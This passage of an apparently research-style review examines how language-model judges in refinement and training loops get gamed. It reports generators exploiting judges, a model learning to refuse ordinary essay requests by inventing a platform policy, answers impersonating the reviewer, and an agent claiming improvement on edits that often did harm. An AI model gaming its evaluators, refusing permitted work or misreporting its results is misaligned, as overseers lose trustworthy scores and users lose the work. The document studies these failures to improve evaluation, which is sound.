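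Shared blind spots alone do not explain the gap. Pan and colleagues argue that the judge and author have the same blind spots because they are the same model, so the author drifts towards writing that both overrate. But the same model played both roles in all four settings, so the gap should have persisted when the judge and author had different histories. The control judge should also have overrated the essays, and it did not.

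The gap disappeared even in an unequal setting where the judge could see three earlier rounds. This counts against another possible explanation, that the judge raises its score when it can see that the author followed its request for more depth. That leaves a narrower version of the original idea, in which both models misread the rubric in the same way because they have read the same exchange. The experiment can't settle this, because with only 23 essays per setting, a real gap could fail to reach significance. Pan and colleagues also never paired two different models, which would have shown whether sharing weights matters.

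Other work also suggests that a blind spot can depend on context. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models identical errors, either in their own output or in text from outside. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in code, documents and presentation scripts. The study scored each type of review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the conversation that had produced the work scored 21.7%. A single review in that conversation scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the fresh review. Song originally reported that the fresh review also had a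 clear advantage over the single review, but narrowed the claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. Reviewing repeatedly within one conversation, as many refinement loops do, seems to make error detection worse, although the fresh and repeated reviews also differed in language.

### Self-bias, and three meanings of reward hacking

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied loops in which a model revises its own work for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if it scores it higher than the previous version. Six models translated sentences into English, wrote texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and solved mathematics problems. The paper defines self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus the output's true quality, averaged over many outputs. A second statistic measures whether the scoring errors skew in one direction.

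Self-bias grew in all three tasks. For translation, Xu and colleagues mostly estimated quality by automatically comparing the output with a reference translation. A graduate student also marked 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's marks showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

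In one example, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions changed "at this point" to "currently" and then to "presently", but left the meaning wrong. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to 0, a perfect mark, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

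Some of the growth comes from keeping the highest of several noisy scores, which would add about 1.6 standard deviations for eleven equally good versions. Noise can't account for all of it, though. When the models paraphrased another system's translations, quality fell and self-bias increased, so they also seem to favour their own style. The revised translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure.

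In the concept task, revision raised the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required concept from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round. The share then stopped rising, but GPT-3.5's estimate of its own success was well above the actual figure.

Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of harm in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. As Jane Pan and colleagues describe the experiment, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. The measurements came from simulated readers.

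The three studies therefore define the problem differently. For Jane Pan and colleagues, reward hacking is a growing gap between the judge's score and human scores on the same rubric. For Alexander Pan and colleagues, it is a harmful side effect on something the score leaves out. Their loop would count as reward hacking even if the judge measured engagement perfectly. The builder would have to add toxicity to the criteria, because a more accurate judge of engagement would not help.

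Self-bias can exist before any revision. GPT-3.5 overrated its translations by 19.6 points at the start, and ten rounds of revision added only 2.3 points. But in the essay experiment, its scores started close to the human scores and diverged from them during the loop.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use newer models, but none tracks human ratings over successive rounds the way the essay experiment did or repeats its comparison between a weaker and a stronger model. Most check the loop's judge against other language models.

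*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Rohan Alexander, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Seven models each wrote data science projects, with code and a short paper, and each also served as grader, for 49 writer-grader pairings and 147 runs. The writer received the grader's scores and comments on 26 criteria and a report on whether the code ran, then revised twice. The average score given by the grader that provided the feedback rose from 59% to 76%.

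The six models other than the writer also graded the work, and their average score rose from 58% to 73%. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the grader changed, although the six usually included the model that had guided the revision. Alexander also let the writers revise twice without feedback, or use all their allotted time and tool calls in one session. The table gives the six graders' average scores, in per cent.

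| Writer | First version | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |

For the top four writers, one long session scored within three points of revision with feedback. Much of the apparent effect of the judge's comments therefore comes from the extra work. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception. Its early projects often presented generated data as real, which meant a score of zero, and the feedback included this criticism.

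Graders that agree with one another can all miss the same errors. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a finished project that averaged 95%. Invented data cut the average to 14%, but a wrong headline result lowered it only to 92%, and a causal claim the analysis couldn't support lowered it only to 93%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every copy full marks. A writer revising to please these graders would have little reason to correct most of the faults. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses a program to score revisions, so that errors that two judges share aren't counted as improvement.

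A finding from the same experiment weakly parallels the model-size result. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own final projects 37 points higher than the other six graders did, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own 7 points lower and GPT-6 Sol 3 points lower. But the models that overrated themselves also tended to score other models' projects generously, and there were no human ratings to show which graders were right.

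A similar pattern appears when an agent revises research papers. In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an agent spent five rounds revising 30 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, 25 of which had been rejected. It could change the code and run new experiments as well as edit the text. The reviewer that guided most of the revisions kept no memory of earlier versions. The average score it gave rose by 1.16 points from the original to the best version of each paper, and the average from a separate AI reviewer rose by 0.65, though taking the best version inflates both figures.

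Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved. The agent resolved 128 of 150 complaints about execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 about the underlying idea. Still, agreement between two AI reviewers is limited evidence. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores are noisy too, and *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.264 between people reviewing the same paper.

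Hatzel and colleagues tried to game an AI reviewer. Over ten rounds, one model reviewed and edited 984 papers, with instructions that ranged from making only cosmetic changes to getting the paper accepted by any means, including fabricating results. Scores rose for only 36% of the papers. No human raters assessed the edited versions.

Some papers measure improvement by the verdicts of the same judge that guided the revisions. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), one model maps the structure of arguments in essays and another reviews the result. The acceptance rate rose from 34.6% to 91.3% within five rounds, but if each round were a new attempt with a 34.6% chance of approval, 88% would pass within five. The developers also compared the first and final versions for ten essays, which is better evidence that the revisions helped, though the sample is very small. In *HLER* (2026), which describes a system that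 writes economics papers, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10, with clarity rising by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3.

People rated the results in a few cases. In *LLM Review* (2026), a group of small models wrote stories and revised them using one another's feedback. On a five-point scale, human and AI scores for the stories differed by less than 0.02 points on average. The AI's scores for two of the five criteria began to fall after the fourth round, but the human ratings don't show whether people would have noticed the same decline.

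In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), raters preferred images revised under a critic's guidance to images from parallel sampling alone. The critic could compare each image with a prompt that asked for specific things, such as a mouse hidden behind a key. Revising web pages has worked less consistently. In *VisRefiner* (2026), people compared pages before and after one revision and saw no noticeable improvement in many of them, even with larger models.

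### Comments that carry outside information

Revision works more reliably when the feedback contains something the generator could not have worked out alone. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) calls revision without external feedback "intrinsic" and distinguishes it from revision guided by search results, code execution, people or other models. Gains from externally guided revision don't show that a model can find its own mistakes. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains from both kinds of revision, but they were steadier when the model could consult outside sources.

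Xu and colleagues tested the difference within their translation loop by replacing the model's own feedback with comments from a program with access to the reference translation. The program reported each error's location, type and severity, but not how to correct it. All three models they tested then improved over the rounds and showed less self-bias. In the example about the mice, GPT-4 reached a nearly correct translation in two revisions, so it had the knowledge to fix the mistake once the feedback identified it. However, few loops used in practice have a reference answer.

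Programmers have an equivalent, because they can run the code. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a set of programming-contest problems with no perfect solution, four models spent four hours rewriting their programs and received a contest score after each attempt. Average performance rose by more than 400 points, and the best model reached a rating in the top 12% of human contestants. Such feedback is still limited by what it measures, as the programs tuned to one speed test showed.

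Revision can make a project worse even when the feedback is accurate. Alexander's writers received a report of every failed script, yet 26 of 294 revisions broke a working project. In 24 of those cases, the writer had run out of time or tool calls before finishing. After two revisions, 79% of the projects revised with feedback ran, compared with 80% of those revised without it. A scaffold that kept the last working version would have prevented some of these failures.

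A judge can also help without outside information, if its complaints are usually right. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 100 olympiad mathematics problems and allowed one revision of each answer that a reviewer rejected. The reviewers had no answer key, and Tanveer scored the results by automatic comparison with the known answers. Without review, 52 answers were right. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, raised this to 64 and made no right answer wrong. When Gemini reviewed its own work, the total was 58, too small a gain to rule out chance.

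Gemini caught more of its own errors than the other reviewer did, 85% against 56%. But it rejected 18 of its 52 right answers, while the other reviewer rejected only one. Gemini kept its original answer in 15 of those 18 cases, and in the other three it switched to a wrong one. If it had abandoned all 18 and still fixed the same nine wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen to 43%. A generator that follows comments more often could therefore do worse in this loop than with no review.

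## Experiments with larger judges, panels and judges that answer first

When a generator has found answers that one judge wrongly accepts, a builder can switch to a larger judge, add judges from other companies, or make the judge solve the task before it assesses the answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tried all three on answers that had come to score well with a judge.

To produce those answers, Zhou trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on its own verdicts. The model answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then judged its own answers, accepting or rejecting each without seeing the correct one. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. A held-out check measured accuracy by comparing each final number with the correct one. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%,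 while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

The wrong answers that passed were neatly laid out, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those that had passed before. In a control run, Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

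Accuracy was low partly because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, although it solves 93% of these problems when it can reason. When the generators could reason, they got between 76% and 88% right, and the gap was only about 0.1. The effect also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five training runs.

### How large the gap can get

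Let A be the generator's accuracy, T the judge's true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate. The judge's pass rate is AT + (1 − A)F. Subtracting A gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

gap = (1 − A)F − A(1 − T).

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything (F = T = 1), where it equals 1 − A. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and Zhou's trained model reached 0.74.

This bound follows from arithmetic alone, because no pass rate can exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It shows where there is room for gaming, but not whether a particular judge will be easy to game. If a generator is right 95% of the time, even the worst judge can overstate its accuracy by at most five points. The limit also applies to each task separately, so on a task that the generator never gets right, the pass rate can reach 1 even though every answer is wrong.

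Zhou ranks settings before any search begins by the product of the judge's initial false-positive rate and 1 − A. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and training against its verdicts inflated them less, as this product predicts.

### Other judges accept many of the same errors

Zhou then gave the trained model's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

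| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Using a larger judge helped a little. After training, the 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers and 93% of the right ones. Llama's verdicts had become almost uninformative. It accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 57%, but it also accepted only 65% of right ones.

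Errors do not always transfer this well. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models against separate Qwen judges of several sizes, then had a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge grade the wrong answers those judges had accepted. Llama accepted hardly any of the answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, but some of those that had fooled the larger ones. This may be because a weak judge makes many mistakes that other models don't, while a stronger judge's mistakes are more often shared.

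### The same inflation from selection alone

All the results so far involve training, but Zhou also ran a test in which no model's weights changed. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them itself. Hidden unit tests were the held-out check. The scaffold picked at random among the programs the judge accepted, so this form of best-of-n is very close to a retry loop.

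With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, and 27% of all the programs passed the tests. With 16 programs per problem, it approved the selected program on about 88% of problems, but only 29% of the selected programs passed, so at most a third of the approved ones were correct.

The gap of 0.59 between those last two rates shrank to 0.38 when Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, and to 0.52 with Gemma-3-12B. With Llama-3.1-8B, the result depended on the wording of the instructions. On identical programs, its pass rate was 0.11 below the true rate under a strict prompt and 0.72 above it under a lenient one. A smaller test on competition mathematics, again without training, gave a gap of 0.35 with 16 candidates, although about a third of the answers had no readable final result.

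Selection alone can therefore produce a gap nearly as wide as training did. Training changed the wrong answers until most of them could pass, whereas selection gave the judge 16 chances to accept one of the generator's unchanged wrong programs.

### Why a panel does not escape

If the three judges erred independently, a panel requiring unanimous approval would accept 47% of wrong answers, the product of their individual rates in the table (91%, 57% and 92%). The panel accepted 55%. Most of the failure therefore comes from the individual judges, and shared errors added the other eight points. Qwen and Gemma each accepted more than nine wrong answers in ten, so Llama did nearly all the rejecting. The 55% is from the most favourable of three training runs, and the average over all three was 65%.

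Zhou explains the shared errors by supposing that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a generator's wrong answers look convincing and half look careless, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the careless ones. Each judge alone then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but they accept 36.5% because they agree about which answers look convincing. If a search then makes all the wrong answers convincing, a panel that requires unanimous approval accepts 73% of them, and one that uses a majority vote accepts 97%.

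Zhou proves a general version for any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn a pass into a fail. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is the panel, and where every judge is almost certain to accept, the panel is too. Changing the weights or the number of votes required does not alter this. However, the proof assumes that the judges share a sense of plausibility, and a panel can still help when an answer doesn't fool every member. If the panel requires unanimity, a member that responds to something else, such as a program that runs the code, can still reject a convincing wrong answer.

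Training the generator against the panel's joint verdict raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. A generator trained against three judges seems to learn to write answers that judges in general accept.

Judges share errors even when nobody is searching for those errors. A common measure of this is the effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The correlation was 0.39, so no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time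 and its best member 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Better judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different companies as among three Gemini models. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0%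 to 91.5%. The three-company panel had a lower effective number but was more accurate, at 93.3%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in graded tasks. On medical answers, three language models repeated another judge's wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. The median of their scores was never more accurate than the best single judge, although that judge was picked with hindsight, which favours it.

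### A judge that answers first

Zhou also changed what the judge does before it gives a verdict. The simplest change was to tell the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure. The judge still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. In commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own final answer before comparing, and the scaffold accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate's answer throughout. The test covered 128 problems, so this is about one wrong approval.

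On the full test set, Zhou hid each candidate answer until the judge had given its own. The judge then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer makes the judge more likely to accept it, unless the judge has already given its own answer.

The amount the judge could write may explain part of the improvement. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens and had to return only scores and a short explanation, so it had little space to work through a problem. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems blind had reasoning switched on and 2,048 tokens. In the programming test, the judging step had thousands of tokens, and the benefit was smaller. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own solution before judging, its gap with 16 candidates fell from 0.38 to 0.23. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of its own solutions were wrong.

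The reason commit-first judging works also sets its limit. Suppose a candidate is wrong and the judge accepts it. The judge's own answer must then be the same wrong answer. So the false-positive rate can't exceed the share of those problems that the judge gets wrong itself:

F ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on problems where the candidate is wrong).

Qwen3-4B got 7% of all the problems wrong, and the generator failed on about 80% of all the problems. Even if all the judge's errors were on problems the generator failed, the limit on the false-positive rate would be about 9%. The observed rate is lower because two wrong answers to the same problem usually differ. If the judge forms its answer independently of the candidate, the builder can also measure the judge's accuracy before any candidate exists. A false-positive rate far above the limit, such as the 72%, shows that the judge didn't answer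 independently.

This limit is especially useful in a retry loop. Suppose the judge solves each problem once and the scaffold stores that answer. On the 93% of problems where the stored answer is right, the loop can never end in a wrong approval, however many attempts it makes. On the other 7%, the judge rejects every right answer, and the loop continues until the generator produces the same wrong answer as the judge or the budget runs out. More attempts can therefore raise the share of problems that end in a wrong approval from about 1% to at most 7%. An ordinary judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers has no such limit. But the scaffold has to keep the first answer, because a judge that solves the problem again for each attempt could make a new mistake each time.

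Zhou also trained the generator against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

### What evaluation software ships with

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined the default judge templates of eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including DeepEval, Ragas and LangChain. Three of the 27 templates were for subjective tasks, where committing to an answer has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 used commit-first judging.

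Nine of the 24 templates told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the candidate answer already in view, much like the instruction under which Zhou's false-positive rate was still 72%. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typo. Thirteen templates gave the judge a reference answer, but the judge still made the decision alone. Builders start from these templates and may have changed them in the systems they deployed.

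Gozel then tested one of these templates, DeepEval's G-Eval, set up as its documentation recommends, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from unit tests that the search could use. In each of twelve rounds, Sonnet wrote eight programs and the best two were the starting point for the next round, with no change to any model's weights. Gozel calls this best-of-n, but passing the winners on also makes it a kind of refinement loop.

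A program counted as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 and failed a hidden set of tests. On two tasks, the generator wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to game. The table gives the results for the other two. Each run produced 96 programs.

| Task | Judge | Wrongly approved (two runs) | Hidden checks passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging number intervals | G-Eval | 90 and 93 | 67% in both runs |
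| Merging number intervals | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 100% in both runs |
| Parsing written durations | G-Eval | 37 and 41 | 100% in both runs |
| Parsing written durations | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 96% in one run, 67% in the other |

In the interval task, the program had to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged consecutive intervals, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. The judge quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. The generator and the judge had evidently interpreted "touching" in the same way, and none of the visible tests distinguished this interpretation from the correct one.

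This is strong evidence that the judge approved bad code, but weaker evidence that the search found the error. In the second run, the judge wrongly approved 93 of the 96 programs, including at least five of the first eight. The generator often made this mistake from the start, and nothing in the loop selected against it.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Commit-first judging removed the problem on the interval task because the judge committed to a correct program. On the duration task, the judge's program wrongly accepted malformed input, and the judge favoured programs with the same fault. In one run, the generator's programs settled at 67% on the hidden checks, the same score as the judge's own program, while the loop's score was 0.99. In the other run, they improved beyond the judge's program.

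Under the ordinary template, the programs for this task recovered by the final round in both runs. A builder who adopted commit-first judging after seeing the interval results would have gotten worse programs for this task and could not have known it from the scores.

Gozel proposes testing the judge beforehand by having it solve each task a few times and running its solutions through checks hidden from it. With three attempts per task, this cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts, and Haiku solved it every time. Neither solved the duration task.

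Haiku also did better as an ordinary judge. With the same template on the interval task, it wrongly approved 4 of 96 programs, and the final programs were correct. The larger judge had wrongly approved 90 and 93. Haiku's result comes from a single run, but the cheaper model was clearly the safer judge here because it interpreted the task correctly.

Three attempts are too few to trust the test in close cases, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. That score also fits poorly with the interval result. If Opus solved that task only a third of the time, it would commit to a correct program in both runs only one time in nine, so either its true rate was higher or the two clean runs were partly luck. A builder could depend less on luck by checking the specific answer the judge has committed to.

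The experiment also had only four short tasks, one generator and two runs of each main comparison, and every model came from Anthropic. The task description did not justify one of the three checks in the interval task's hidden test suite. Removing that check lowers the faulty programs' final score from 67% to 50% but does not change any of the counts of wrong approvals. Gozel, who discloses founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, published the test suites and run records, so others can recompute the results.

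### Judges that reason at length

Many recent judges write out a chain of reasoning before they score. They can use it to solve the task themselves, but they read the candidate first and don't have to commit to an answer of their own. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether the reasoning protects judges from being gamed when a generator trains against their scores.

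Liu and colleagues used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a proxy for true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then trained three generators against each judge. Generators trained against judges without reasoning eventually got almost perfect scores from those judges but poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. A larger judge only delayed this. Generators trained against the reasoning judges also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, which looked like real improvement.

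When the researchers then read the outputs, they found that one generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it declined, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. All of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this pattern. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick did not stop it. A related trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this generator's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

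The result shows that a held-out judge can be fooled along with the judges used in the loop. The loop never used gpt-oss-120b's scores of the generator, so they qualified as a held-out check, but gpt-oss-120b shared the smaller judges' weakness. The small judges had learned from its written reasoning, which may have passed the weakness on. When reasoning judges were trained without examples of that reasoning, the generator gamed them in the ordinary way, and gpt-oss-120b could detect it.

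Testing the judges beforehand would have given little warning, because on a fixed set of outputs the best non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the best reasoning judge did. However, the generators that learned the refusal trick improved only slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps. An untrained generator would rarely write anything like that trick, so a best-of-16 loop would be unlikely to select it.

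### The judge's ability and the gap to the generator

Builders often use a cheap judge to check a more capable generator. One worry is that the judge's reliability depends on the gap in ability between them, so that every improvement in the generator makes the same judge less reliable. Alternatively, its reliability may depend mostly on its own ability, whatever generator it faces.

Google DeepMind's experiments fit the first view. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The generator soon overtook the judge at solving the problems. As training continued, the judge gave higher scores while accuracy fell. Late in training, nearly all the generator's answers included text impersonating the judge or another reviewer.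 When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the gaming began sooner. But weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the generator, so this result fits both views.

Wang tried to separate them by pairing two small generators with judges of different sizes on GSM8K, in twelve combinations. In one comparison, a generator with 0.5 billion parameters was paired with a judge about six times its size, and one with 1.5 billion was paired with a judge about five times its size. The first judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 training steps, while the second judge's took about 90. If the size gap determined the speed, the first should have taken at least as long as the second. The second judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

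Within each model family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but size did not predict much across families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rise in the false-positive rate ranged from 37% of the maximum possible for a Qwen judge to 85% for an OLMo judge. Even the Qwen judge was accepting about half of all wrong answers by the end.

These results favour the judge's own ability as the explanation, but twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, as Wang acknowledges. In eleven of them the judge was at least as large as the generator, and in the twelfth the two were about equally good at the problems. None of the combinations therefore had a judge clearly weaker than its generator, which is the case that worries builders most.

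Kenton and colleagues partly compensated for a weak judge by training a critic to argue against each answer before the judge decided. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training on the correct answers, and no longer collapsed afterwards. When the critic's arguments had no length limit, it won almost every time by making them long, so it too had begun to game the judge. In early trials, a fixed critic that wasn't trained alongside the generator gave no benefit, so adding an off-the-shelf critic to a retry loop may achieve little.

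The broadest evidence on loops without training comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), who studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often the answers a judge accepted were right than the generator's answers overall, which is the gain a long retry loop would bring. This figure predicted the actual gains well in trials with up to ten attempts. The gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model judged itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

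A capable judge from another family is therefore a sensible default for an ordinary retry loop. The two findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues tested ordinary outputs, while Zhou's transferred errors came from a generator that was trained to get high ratings from a judge. The advantage of using a different family shrinks as the two models' answers become more alike.

### Why open-ended work is different

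Commit-first judging needs an answer that a program can compare with the judge's own, and the flood report doesn't provide one. The judge could write its own report first, but two good reports on the same town would differ in almost every sentence, so a scaffold that required a match would reject nearly everything. Having the judge decide whether the two reports were equally good would mean scoring a visible draft again.

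A reference answer can even mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given a correct reference summary of a news article, but not the article, was no better at finding errors in another summary. Giving the judge the article alone improved its precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding the reference removed 82% of that improvement. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. A summary written by the judge itself would probably mislead it at least as much, since that summary might also contain errors.

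Some parts of an open-ended task have single answers. Before reading the flood report, a judge with the town's records could work out the year of the last flood and the total cost of the barriers, and a program could compare both with the report. This would catch invented figures, but not an incoherent argument or an omitted neighbourhood.

Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests in advance, but has not tried it. If the tests were executable, a program could check the draft against them. A fixed rubric would stop the judge from adjusting its criteria to suit the draft, but the judge would still have to decide whether the draft meets them. The limit set by the judge's error rate would no longer apply, because that limit depends on comparing two answers.

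## Experiments that change what the judge can see

A judge may approve a bad output because it lacks skill or information. Researchers can separate these two causes by keeping the judge the same and changing what it reads.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* varied whether the judge could see the documents an assistant had retrieved. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the retrieved passages did not settle the question. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When the same judge also read the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

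The researchers repeated the comparison on a set of labelled claims with three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it didn't flag, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Showing a judge the source therefore raised its score by about twenty points, while paying for a better judge raised the score by about two at most.

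Missing evidence does more harm in a refinement loop, because the generator acts on the judge's mistaken complaints. On an instruction-following task, outputs initially met 84% of the constraints. After revision guided by a judge that could not see the instructions, they met 70%, and each further round made them worse. A generator told only to revise reached 87%, and one given an exact list of the failed constraints reached 90%. A judge that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that saw neither, which matters because few builders would hide the whole task from a judge.

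Judges can work with a small amount of evidence if it is the right evidence. With only the most relevant 11% of a source, a judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints by about two thirds.

### A result that the files do not contain

In those experiments, the missing evidence was text that a builder could have added to the judge's prompt. Park and Choi studied a harder case, in which success depends on how people respond to the output. Their agent edited a web app's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing copy to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator counted the sign-ups from a fixed group of artificial visitors. It calculated their chance of signing up from the page's size, the number of sign-up steps, the length of the copy and whether the page had a clear sign-up button. Before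 each run, Park and Choi checked that the agent could not reach the simulator through the network or the file system.

Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed an edit and a gate decided whether to keep it. If the gate rejected the edit, the scaffold restored the previous version and gave the agent the reason. Park and Choi compared three gates, with three runs each:

- **The agent's own claim.** The gate accepted any edit that the agent described as an improvement.
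- **A stronger model.** This judge read all the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and be wary of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
- **The simulator.** The gate accepted an edit only if the number of sign-ups rose.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its edits brought no improvement or did harm. That share was the same under all three gates, so the differences in the table come from which edits each gate let through. The sign-up counts are averages over three runs, and the average starting count was 33.

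| Gate | Useless or harmful edits accepted | Improvements rejected | Highest sign-up count | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 100% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 100 | 87 |
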